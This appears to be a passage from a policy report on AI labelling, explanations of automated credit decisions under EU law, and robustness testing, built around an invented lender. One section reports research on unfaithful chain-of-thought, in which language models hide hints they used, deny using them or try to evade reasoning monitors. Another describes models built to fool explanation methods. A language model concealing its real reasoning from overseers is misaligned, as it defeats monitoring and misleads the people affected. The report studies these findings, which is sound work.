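| 1 percent | 85 percent |
| 10 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent |

The first row applies to the invented lender if it uses such a detector to look for faked payslips and 1 percent of the payslips are fake. If the lender refused everyone whose payslip the detector flagged, most of the people it refused would be honest, so a flag is a reason to ask for the original document.

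A detector that looks for a known watermark can have a far lower false-alarm rate than one that relies on style, but it finds only the watermarks it was built to detect. If it finds none, the picture could still come from another company's model, or from one that someone runs without watermarking.

At present, someone checking a picture may have to try each provider's detector in turn, which leads to more false alarms. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine pictures, and their mistakes are independent, about 18 percent of genuine pictures will be flagged at least once. Signatories have promised a common solution by 2 February 2027. IPTC describes two options: a standard way to route queries to the right detector, or a readable marker in the content that identifies the detector.

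The Commission defines reliability as accurate identification in normal conditions, and robustness as accurate identification after common alterations or attacks. Its guidelines set no maximum error rate for either. Different limits would harm different people, because a detector that needs strong evidence to flag content misses more deepfakes, while one that needs less wrongly flags more photographers' and writers' own work as AI output.

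### Whether labels change what people believe

Even a correct label may not affect readers as legislators hope. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made participants rate them as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

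Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, another saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

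The results may differ because readers can judge a headline by little except its source, whereas they can assess the reasons given in an argument. Both studies were survey experiments, so they do not establish how people respond after seeing thousands of labels in their ordinary feeds. Neither result suggests that an AI label helps people tell true content from false. The label lowered trust in both true and false content in one experiment and had no measurable effect in the other.

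Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely on its own, so the wording of a label matters. The code's optional EU icon has variants that distinguish "generated" from "modified" content, but DLA Piper reports that the basic "AI" symbol is enough. The fuller labels were clearer in user tests in several member states. Given the experiments, the code should probably have required the descriptive word, at least where a person did most of the work.

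Telling people that they are talking to a machine can still be useful, even if it doesn't change what they believe. For example, they may want to know before they disclose a debt problem to it.

### Information integrity and technical feasibility

Companies have found it easier to tell users that AI is involved than to mark its output. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports that companies submitted voluntarily under the Hiroshima process, published in April 2025. Most organisations disclosed AI involvement through user policies and the design of their interfaces, although a statement in a user policy alone would not satisfy Article 50(1). Larger firms were piloting watermarks, signatures and similar tools, but adoption remained limited. It has probably grown since, because the reports predate the EU's marking duty by more than a year.

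The OECD's clause on information integrity applies only where mechanisms are "technically feasible", which could excuse a company that finds marking AI-generated content too expensive. The European Commission explains the same phrase more precisely for Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. A solution is feasible if currently available technology can deliver it for that type of content and system, regardless of the provider's own resources, so a small company can't call a watermark infeasible just because it has no engineer who could build one. Cost is a separate consideration, and providers have to improve their marking as the state of the art advances.

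Article 50 leaves some gaps even when every provider complies. It applies to AI systems, not directly to general-purpose models, and the Commission only encourages developers of free and open-source models to include marking. Somebody could download such a model, run it without a watermark and post the results as a private individual without breaking the article's rules. Extending the marking duty to models would cover some of these cases, though users who control the software can often switch the marking off.

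Marking also addresses only one part of information integrity, because it does not show whether content is accurate. An AI summary of a council meeting that no editor has reviewed needs a label even if it is accurate, and a report written by a person needs no label even if it is false. A perfect watermark would prove that the invented lender's chatbot wrote an answer about interest rates, but the customer would still have to check whether the rate was right.

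## Explaining a decision so that it can be challenged

Telling applicants that a model scored their application does not explain why the lender turned it down. Principle 1.3 covers reasons in clause iii and challenges in clause iv, but it qualifies the duty to explain so heavily that a company could comply while explaining very little. EU law gives refused applicants a firmer right to an explanation, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that explanation must contain.

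### Three rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Under Article 22, a company may take them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

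A company can't always avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the agency's score as an automated decision in itself. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide on a contract. A lender whose staff nearly always follow the score would therefore be unwise to assume that their involvement exempts it from the rules.

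A refused borrower may have two further rights, one under the revised Consumer Credit Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, 2023) and one under the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A computer takes a significant decision alone | A creditor uses automated processing of personal data to assess a borrower | A deployer bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
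| What the person can obtain | Meaningful information about the logic, and their own data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What they can do next | Ask for human intervention, state their view, contest the decision | State their view, ask for a review of the assessment and the decision | Complain to an authority under Article 85 |

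Article 86 covers decisions that people take with a system's help, but it gives no right to a review. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may therefore be limited. That is probably true for loans, but Article 86 adds more in recruitment. A recruiter may reject an applicant after reading a system's ranking, and the applicant may then have no purely automated decision to contest under the GDPR.

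The directive fits the invented lender best because it covers any automated assessment, even if a loan officer makes the decision. However, people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had missed the 20 November deadline, so refused applicants there still depend mainly on the GDPR.

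The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but they were not yet law when the AI part took effect in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22.

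### What the court requires

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, so the explanation didn't match the refusal.

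An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

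The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

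The CJEU also held that complexity doesn't relieve a company of the duty to explain, so a company can't use infeasibility as an excuse, as it could under clause iii of Principle 1.3.

The CJEU's ruling is less helpful to a person who suspects that the explanation is false. CK can see and correct her own data, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, which she could have used to test the explanation.

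Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. It also found that Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access as a rule when access would reveal a trade secret. Leaving the decision to an authority or court is sensible, since a company that wants to keep its method secret shouldn't judge its own claim. But the process is slow. CK won her first court decision in October 2019, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

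### The OECD's advice, applied to a refused loan

The OECD suggests optional ways to explain a decision. Companies "may consider" naming the main factors or the "determinant" ones, describing the data and the logic or algorithm they used, or explaining why a case that looks similar turned out differently. The OECD doesn't define the difference between a main factor and a determinant one.

What an explanation should contain also depends on who it is for. The BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, notes that US regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", while the OECD's idea of it focuses more on the customer. A supervisor checking a bank's capital may want the first kind of explanation, but it would be of little use to someone seeking a car loan.

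A second formula makes the options easier to compare. Suppose the invented lender uses this one for larger loans:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt ratio

Income is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros. The debt ratio is the percentage of that income spent on repaying debts. The lender approves the loan if the score is zero or above. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has a debt ratio of 40 percent scores 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, so the lender refuses.

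To follow the OECD's suggestion about similar cases, the lender could compare this applicant with someone who also earns €30,000 but has a debt ratio of 22 percent. That person scores 0.1 and gets the loan, which suggests that debt made the difference. But the lender could instead choose someone with a debt ratio of 40 percent and an income of €52,000, who scores 0.08 and also gets the loan, and that would suggest income made the difference. The lender should therefore explain why it chose its comparison cases, and it should use made-up ones to avoid revealing a customer's finances.

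### Models that people can read

The formula is an inherently interpretable model, because a person can follow the whole calculation. Short lists of rules, small decision trees and additive models are also inherently interpretable. An additive model uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The advantage of all these models is that the model itself is the explanation, so the explanation always matches the calculation behind the decision.

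This advantage shrinks as the formula gets longer. A formula that adds up 300 inputs is as simple in principle as the lender's, but no applicant could check it in a few minutes.

For larger models, developers use post hoc methods, which produce an explanation after the model has given its output. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations are the two most relevant to a refused applicant. Both also work on the lender's small formula, where readers can see exactly what they do.

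### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the score of an average applicant. A common way to calculate the shares comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff fairly among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced a method called SHAP. The share of input *i* is

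φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't include *i*. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the others stay at the baseline. The last bracket is the change in output when input *i* switches from the baseline to the applicant's value. The fraction in front weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could switch.

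Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. The baseline here is someone who earns €40,000 and has a debt ratio of 30 percent, which gives a score of 0.1. Switching income to the refused applicant's €30,000 lowers the score to −0.3, and then switching the debt ratio to 40 percent lowers it to −0.8. In the opposite order, the score goes from 0.1 to −0.4 and then to −0.8. Either way, income accounts for −0.4 and debt for −0.5, so debt is the main reason for the refusal. The two shares add up to −0.9, the whole difference between the two scores.

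Now suppose the lender uses a baseline of €50,000 and 30 percent, perhaps because those figures describe its typical borrower rather than its typical applicant. The baseline score is 0.5, income accounts for −0.8 and debt still accounts for −0.5. Income is now the main reason, although the applicant and the formula haven't changed.

The result also depends on whether the lender explains the score or the decision. To explain the decision, it can count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, then apply the same Shapley formula:

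| Baseline | What the lender explains | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 and 30 percent | Score | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| €40,000 and 30 percent | Decision | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| €50,000 and 30 percent | Score | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| €50,000 and 30 percent | Decision | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, debt has no share. Someone with the baseline income of €50,000 and a debt ratio of 40 percent scores exactly zero, which is enough to pass, so the debt ratio never changes the decision on its own.

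All four rows are correct. An applicant who receives only one could reasonably conclude that they should pay off debts, or that doing so is pointless, depending on which row it is. Neither the OECD's "main factors" nor the "main elements" in Article 86 specifies a baseline, so a lender could pick whichever reason causes it the least trouble. The lender should choose a baseline before it sees any complaints and describe it in every explanation.

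### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0

The applicant's actual inputs are *x*, the altered inputs are *x′*, *f* is the score, and *d* measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The method needs no baseline and doesn't require the lender to reveal its weights. The CJEU suggested that a court could accept this kind of explanation.

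Lowering the refused applicant's debt ratio from 40 to 24 percent would reverse the refusal if their income stayed at €30,000, because 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Raising their income to €50,000 would also reverse it if the debt ratio stayed at 40 percent.

To decide which change is smaller, the lender has to compare 16 percentage points of debt with €20,000 of income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided the change in each input by how much that input typically varies. Suppose debt ratios typically vary by 10 points and incomes by €10,000. The debt change then counts as 1.6 and the income change as 2, so the lender would tell the applicant about debt. If incomes typically vary by €15,000, the income change counts as only 1.3, and the lender would tell them about income. The choice of *d* therefore affects which explanation the applicant receives, much as the choice of baseline affects the result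 of feature attribution.

A correct counterfactual can also be bad advice. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and has a debt ratio of 40 percent, so repays €12,000 a year. A letter could correctly say that the applicant would qualify with an income of €50,000 and the same ratio, but keeping the ratio at 40 percent would mean repayments rising to €20,000. Repayments would probably stay the same, so the ratio would fall as income rose and the applicant would qualify at about €38,700. The letter would therefore overstate the raise needed by more than €11,000.

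Counterfactual explanations are more useful to people who want to qualify next time than to people who think the decision was wrong. An applicant told to "reduce your debt ratio to 24 percent" is given a target that depends on the weight of 0.05. If the lender set that weight too high, the applicant could follow the advice perfectly and never learn of the mistake.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

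It is easy to see why two explanations of a two-input formula differ, but usually nobody can see why two explanations of a large model do. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared popular attribution methods on several kinds of data, including credit records, and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Many of the practitioners they asked dealt with this by using rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

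A company can also build a model to produce misleading explanations. SHAP and LIME, another widely used method, alter an applicant's data many times and record how the output changes. Many of the altered records describe combinations that no real person would have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built models that recognised these artificial records. The models based decisions about real people on a characteristic such as race but used a harmless input for the artificial records, so the explanation methods often reported the harmless input as the important one.

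Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models under which two groups of people appeared to need similar changes to be approved. When the researchers slightly altered the inputs, the method found that much smaller changes would be enough for one of the groups. An auditor who looked only at explanations for the unaltered inputs would have missed the difference.

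These were demonstrations, so they don't establish that any lender does this. But a company could more simply try several methods and send applicants the explanation it likes best. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes the methods unsuitable where the company and the recipient have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, in *Explainable AI Policy*, likewise urge policymakers to challenge the reliance on post hoc explanations.

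That objection is strong against using post hoc explanations to prove that a model is fair, but weaker against counterfactuals for a single applicant, because somebody can check them. If the lender claims that a debt ratio of 24 percent would have been enough, an authority can enter 24 percent into the system and see whether it approves the loan. There is no equally simple test for an attribution of −0.5 to debt.

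### Whether explanations help people

Even an accurate explanation may not lead to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following its advice when it was useful, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted participants.

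In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, a loan officer at the invented lender who reads a tidy explanation of a −0.8 may become more confident in the refusal without having checked anything.

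Both studies concern people who work with a system's advice, whereas an applicant has to decide whether to object and on what grounds. Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues (2023) came closer to the applicant's situation in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, in which 267 participants considered a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, while the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight by itself had no detectable effect. However, the experiment measured how fair people thought the process was, and a polite letter that gave a wrong reason might score well on that measure. There is much less evidence on the more important question of whether applicants who receive explanations win more of the appeals they ought to win.

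### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The OECD repeats its warning that explainability may cost some systems accuracy in its 2026 due diligence guidance.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) disputes that this trade-off is general. Rudin argues that complex models often have no significant advantage over well-made simple ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin also points out that a post hoc explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary.

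In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which teams had to explain a complex model of home-equity loans. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how one team, which included Rudin, instead built an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the complex ones.

Readable models can also help people find errors that accuracy scores would hide. Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model on the records of pneumonia patients. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had given them more intensive care. This pattern improved predictions on the historical records, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients. Because the model was additive, doctors could find the asthma term and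 remove it.

The OECD claims only that the trade-off may exist for some types of system, so Rudin's reply doesn't refute it. The trade-off certainly exists for language and images, where nobody has a readable formula that can do what a large neural network does. Finding a good simple model can also take more time and expertise than training a complex one, which supports the OECD's worry about small firms. Small differences in accuracy can matter too. If a readable model is wrong about 7 percent of a lender's borrowers and a complex one about 6 percent, the readable model is wrong about 100 more borrowers in every 10,000.

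For credit scoring, though, a company that claims a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should have to show it. It can build the best interpretable model it can, test both models on the same borrowers and publish the difference. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes guidance on building explainable systems. That guidance, *Task 3*, rightly puts selecting "an appropriately explainable model" before the tools for extracting reasons from it.

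### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what actually drove the answer. This applies both to the explanations it gives when someone asks and to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek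 R1's in 39 percent.

Models also produce misleading reasoning when given no artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

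The most relevant results for high-risk uses come from recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between otherwise equal candidates of different race or sex, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could also infer these characteristics from clues such as the college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a rejected candidate who received it as an explanation would not have learned that bias was one of the causes.

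Asking a model more directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) extended the experiments with hints and found that models often denied using a hint even when the prompt allowed them to use it and their answers showed that they had.

There is some evidence, however, that a model's written reasoning is more reliable on hard tasks. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model can answer an easy question without the written steps, which may then be little more than a justification. When a task is too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps, the text has to contain much of the real reasoning, and the researchers found that models had more difficulty hiding what they were doing. But a decision on a small loan is an easy task. A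 model can produce "refuse" from two numbers without writing anything down, so this is the kind of case where its stated reasons are least trustworthy.

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The experiments still show that a fluent explanation is not evidence of what caused a decision. The invented lender should therefore not let its chatbot decide whether to refuse an applicant. The formula can supply the score, the inputs and the counterfactual, and the chatbot can put them into plain language, as long as someone checks that it hasn't changed the figures.

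A company that lets a language model assess applicants can still test its behaviour. Suppose a lender submits the same application 100 times and the model approves it 12 times. The lender then lowers only the debt ratio, from 40 to 24 percent, and repeats the test, and the model approves it 71 times. This is good evidence that debt affects the result, whatever reasons the model writes. The test also reveals the more serious problem that the same applicant can get a different answer on a different day.

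### What interpretability research can supply

Researchers are also trying to trace what happens inside language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), again from Anthropic, did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Tracing the computation showed that this explanation was wrong, which further questioning would not have established.

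The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the account captured only part of the mechanism. Skilled people also needed hours to interpret it, so a bank couldn't use the method to explain each of several thousand refusals.

Interpretability can already do more for a system as a whole than for explaining individual decisions. Karvonen and Marks located patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent in every case, and usually below 1 percent. The method could help a developer correct a biased system or a regulator investigate one, but it doesn't tell a particular candidate why they weren't invited. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the invented lender doesn't have for its chatbot.

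### The appeal

What an applicant needs to know depends on what they want to challenge:

| Objection | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The inputs the lender used and where they came from |
| The lender misapplied its own rule | The inputs, the calculation and the pass mark |
| The rule ignores something important | A list of what counted, and a person who can consider the rest |
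| The rule is too harsh | The weights and the evidence behind them |
| The rule discriminates | Results for whole groups, which no individual letter can supply |

A good refusal letter can handle the first three rows. The invented lender could write:

> We refused your application because your score was −0.8 and the pass mark is 0. We used a yearly income of €30,000 and debt repayments of €12,000 a year, which is 40 percent of your income. On the same income, you would have qualified with repayments of €7,200 a year or less. If a figure is wrong, or we have missed something, you can write to our review team. A loan officer who has not handled your application will reply within ten working days and can approve the loan.

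The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* includes whom to contact for a human review as part of the explanation. The European Parliament and Council require lenders to tell applicants without delay that they have been refused, and to inform them of the automated assessment, their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The OECD also recommends appeal processes and human review of significant decisions, but it doesn't specify who should carry out the review or how quickly.

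The law is also weak on deadlines. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive sets no deadline for the review, and Article 86 of the AI Act has none either. The GDPR gives a company one month to tell people what it has done about their request, or three if the request is complex. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, calls for guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Under these guidelines, a company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. People could then use those reasons to support a complaint to an authority. This would help, since it is hard to challenge a decision when the company doesn't respond.

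The reviewer has to be able to do more than run the formula again. Suppose the refused applicant replies that they paid off a car loan in March, so their repayments are now €7,000 a year. That lowers their debt ratio to 23.3 percent and raises their score to 0.03, so the reviewer can approve the loan by correcting the figure. Another applicant may have the same score of −0.8 and no errors in the data, but have €20,000 in savings, which the formula does not include. That applicant's appeal can succeed only if the reviewer is allowed to depart from the score.

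Reviewers also need grounds to disagree with the score. People readily accept advice that comes with an explanation, so reviewers should read the applicant's documents before they see the score. The lender can test whether this works by adding invented applications with known mistakes to the ones under review. If reviewers uphold 199 out of 200 refusals, the formula may be very good, but if they also miss most of the planted mistakes, they aren't checking the decisions properly.

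A successful appeal should sometimes help people other than the one who made it. If the lender's records still showed a car loan that the applicant had paid off, the same outdated file may have affected others. The reviewer should be able to order a search for them, because most will have accepted the refusal and gone elsewhere.

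## Testing how the system performs when conditions change

An appeal can correct one decision after somebody notices that it was wrong. Testing can find errors earlier, but only under the conditions the company thinks to test. Even if nobody attacks a system, it can fail because applicants mistype figures, send blurred documents or word the same question in different ways, or because next year's applicants differ from last year's.

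### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and how they measured it. The article sets no numerical level for accuracy or robustness. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could establish how to measure robustness but could not determine how much a system needs.

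A separate paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. That sounds stricter than "appropriate". On a literal reading, the invented lender would never finish, because it could always add another check to its income field. An authority will probably ask whether another check would have been worthwhile, but the article doesn't include that test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

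The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. The invented lender's scoring formula has such a loop because the lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the formula wrongly refuses people with irregular incomes, the lender never learns that they would have repaid, and the mistake carries over into the next set of weights. The duty applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, so a lender whose staff recalculate the weights once a year might argue that it is exempt, although the loop is the same. To test for this, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants who scored just below the pass mark. If they repay as often as people just above it, the formula is rejecting good customers.

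Until the European robustness standard is ready, companies can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. The guide relies partly on the earlier joint draft on accuracy and robustness, so it is likely to change.

### A test plan

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about neural networks, but its general method also works for other models. The first part (ISO/IEC, 2021) describes six steps: state the goals and measures, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system met the goals. If it didn't, the tester returns to whichever step needs work.

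Suppose the invented lender wants software that reads an applicant's income from a photo of a payslip. Its plan could be:

1. **Operating conditions:** domestic payslips, printed or handwritten, photographed at a tilt of up to 15 degrees.
2. **Measure:** the share of payslips from which the software reads the correct income.
3. **Threshold:** at least 90 percent for each type of payslip.
4. **Shifts:** blurred photos that real applicants sent, and sharp photos that staff have blurred or tilted.
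5. **Subgroups:** printed and handwritten payslips, with separate results.
6. **Uncertainty:** the number of payslips in each group and a range for each result.

Testers first have to specify the operating conditions, because ISO/IEC defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. Even a goal such as robustness to unfamiliar inputs is too vague, because a model may handle one unfamiliar input and fail on another, so testers have to limit the inputs. Makers of automated cars do this by specifying the roads, weather and traffic in which a car may drive itself. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such conditions are part of the claim about performance, so a company needs more evidence to claim more.

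In a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC (2025) separates robustness inside the intended conditions from robustness outside them. For software meant to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside those conditions and Austrian German falls outside. Testing the software on Austrian German doesn't mean that it is suitable for Austrians, but it lets users know what to expect. For the invented lender, a blurred payslip is inside the conditions and a Swiss payslip in francs is outside. The lender could test whether the software detects that the Swiss payslip should go to a loan officer. Under the draft, such a handover counts as a way to achieve robustness.

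The draft also requires testers to choose the threshold in advance and to test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. The software might handle a blurred photo or a tilted one but fail on a photo that is both. ISO/IEC still lists this part as a draft, although voting on it has closed.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The series sorts tests into the following groups. The examples are invented:

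| Method | What the tester does | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on a set of cases, then under changed conditions | Compare results for sharp and blurred payslips | Covers only cases like those in the sample |
| Formal | Proves that a property holds for every input within set limits | Prove that small income errors can't change certain decisions | Hard to apply to large models |
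| Empirical | Observes the system in trials or in use, relying partly on judgement | Let two loan officers use the software for a month | Another tester may reach a different conclusion |

The invented lender's formula for small loans is simple enough for a formal proof by hand. The earlier calculation proves that, for applicants who earn up to €5,000 a month, an income error of up to 10 percent can't change the decision if the correct score is more than 5 points from the pass mark. This holds for every such applicant, including those the lender has never seen, which testing a sample could not establish.

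That guarantee is global, meaning it covers every input within the limits. In the second part of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) notes that testers more often verify local guarantees, which are easier to specify. For example, they may prove that a model still recognises one particular photo of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but the proof doesn't cover other photos. A formal method can also end without an answer, and large networks make the calculations difficult.

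A lender that proves its formula is stable still has to measure how many of the formula's decisions are correct, because a formula that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable.

### Testing on later borrowers

The best evidence of how a system handles a real change in conditions comes from data recorded after the change. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) notes that a bank builds a lending model on records from a fixed period, then uses it for a long time with few updates. A test on borrowers from that same period would therefore miss the usual problems, which come from later changes.

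*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) runs a suitable test on about 1.35 million loans. It trains models on loans from before 2010 and tests them separately on each year from 2010 to 2018. The invented lender could do the same on a smaller scale by calculating its weights from older records and testing them on each later year.

Test results can depend on the measure used. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three credit models on later loans using two measures. The first was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averaged between 0.61 and 0.66 across the settings, only modestly better than guessing, but did not get worse over time. The second was the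 Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A lower score is better. It rose by between 0.047 and 0.049, which means the predicted probabilities fitted the later loans less closely.

A model's Brier score can worsen when conditions change, even if its predicted rates are still correct. Suppose a lender predicts a 4 percent risk for every borrower. If 4 percent default in an ordinary year, the Brier score is 0.038. If 9 percent default in a recession, it rises to 0.084. But a lender that had correctly predicted 9 percent would still have scored 0.082, because individual defaults are harder to predict at a 9 percent default rate than at 4 percent. The lender should also compare the predicted rate with the actual one, because the Brier score barely reflects the serious error of predicting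 4 percent when 9 percent default.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) offers another way to separate an ageing model from a harder year. It divides the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the new period:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

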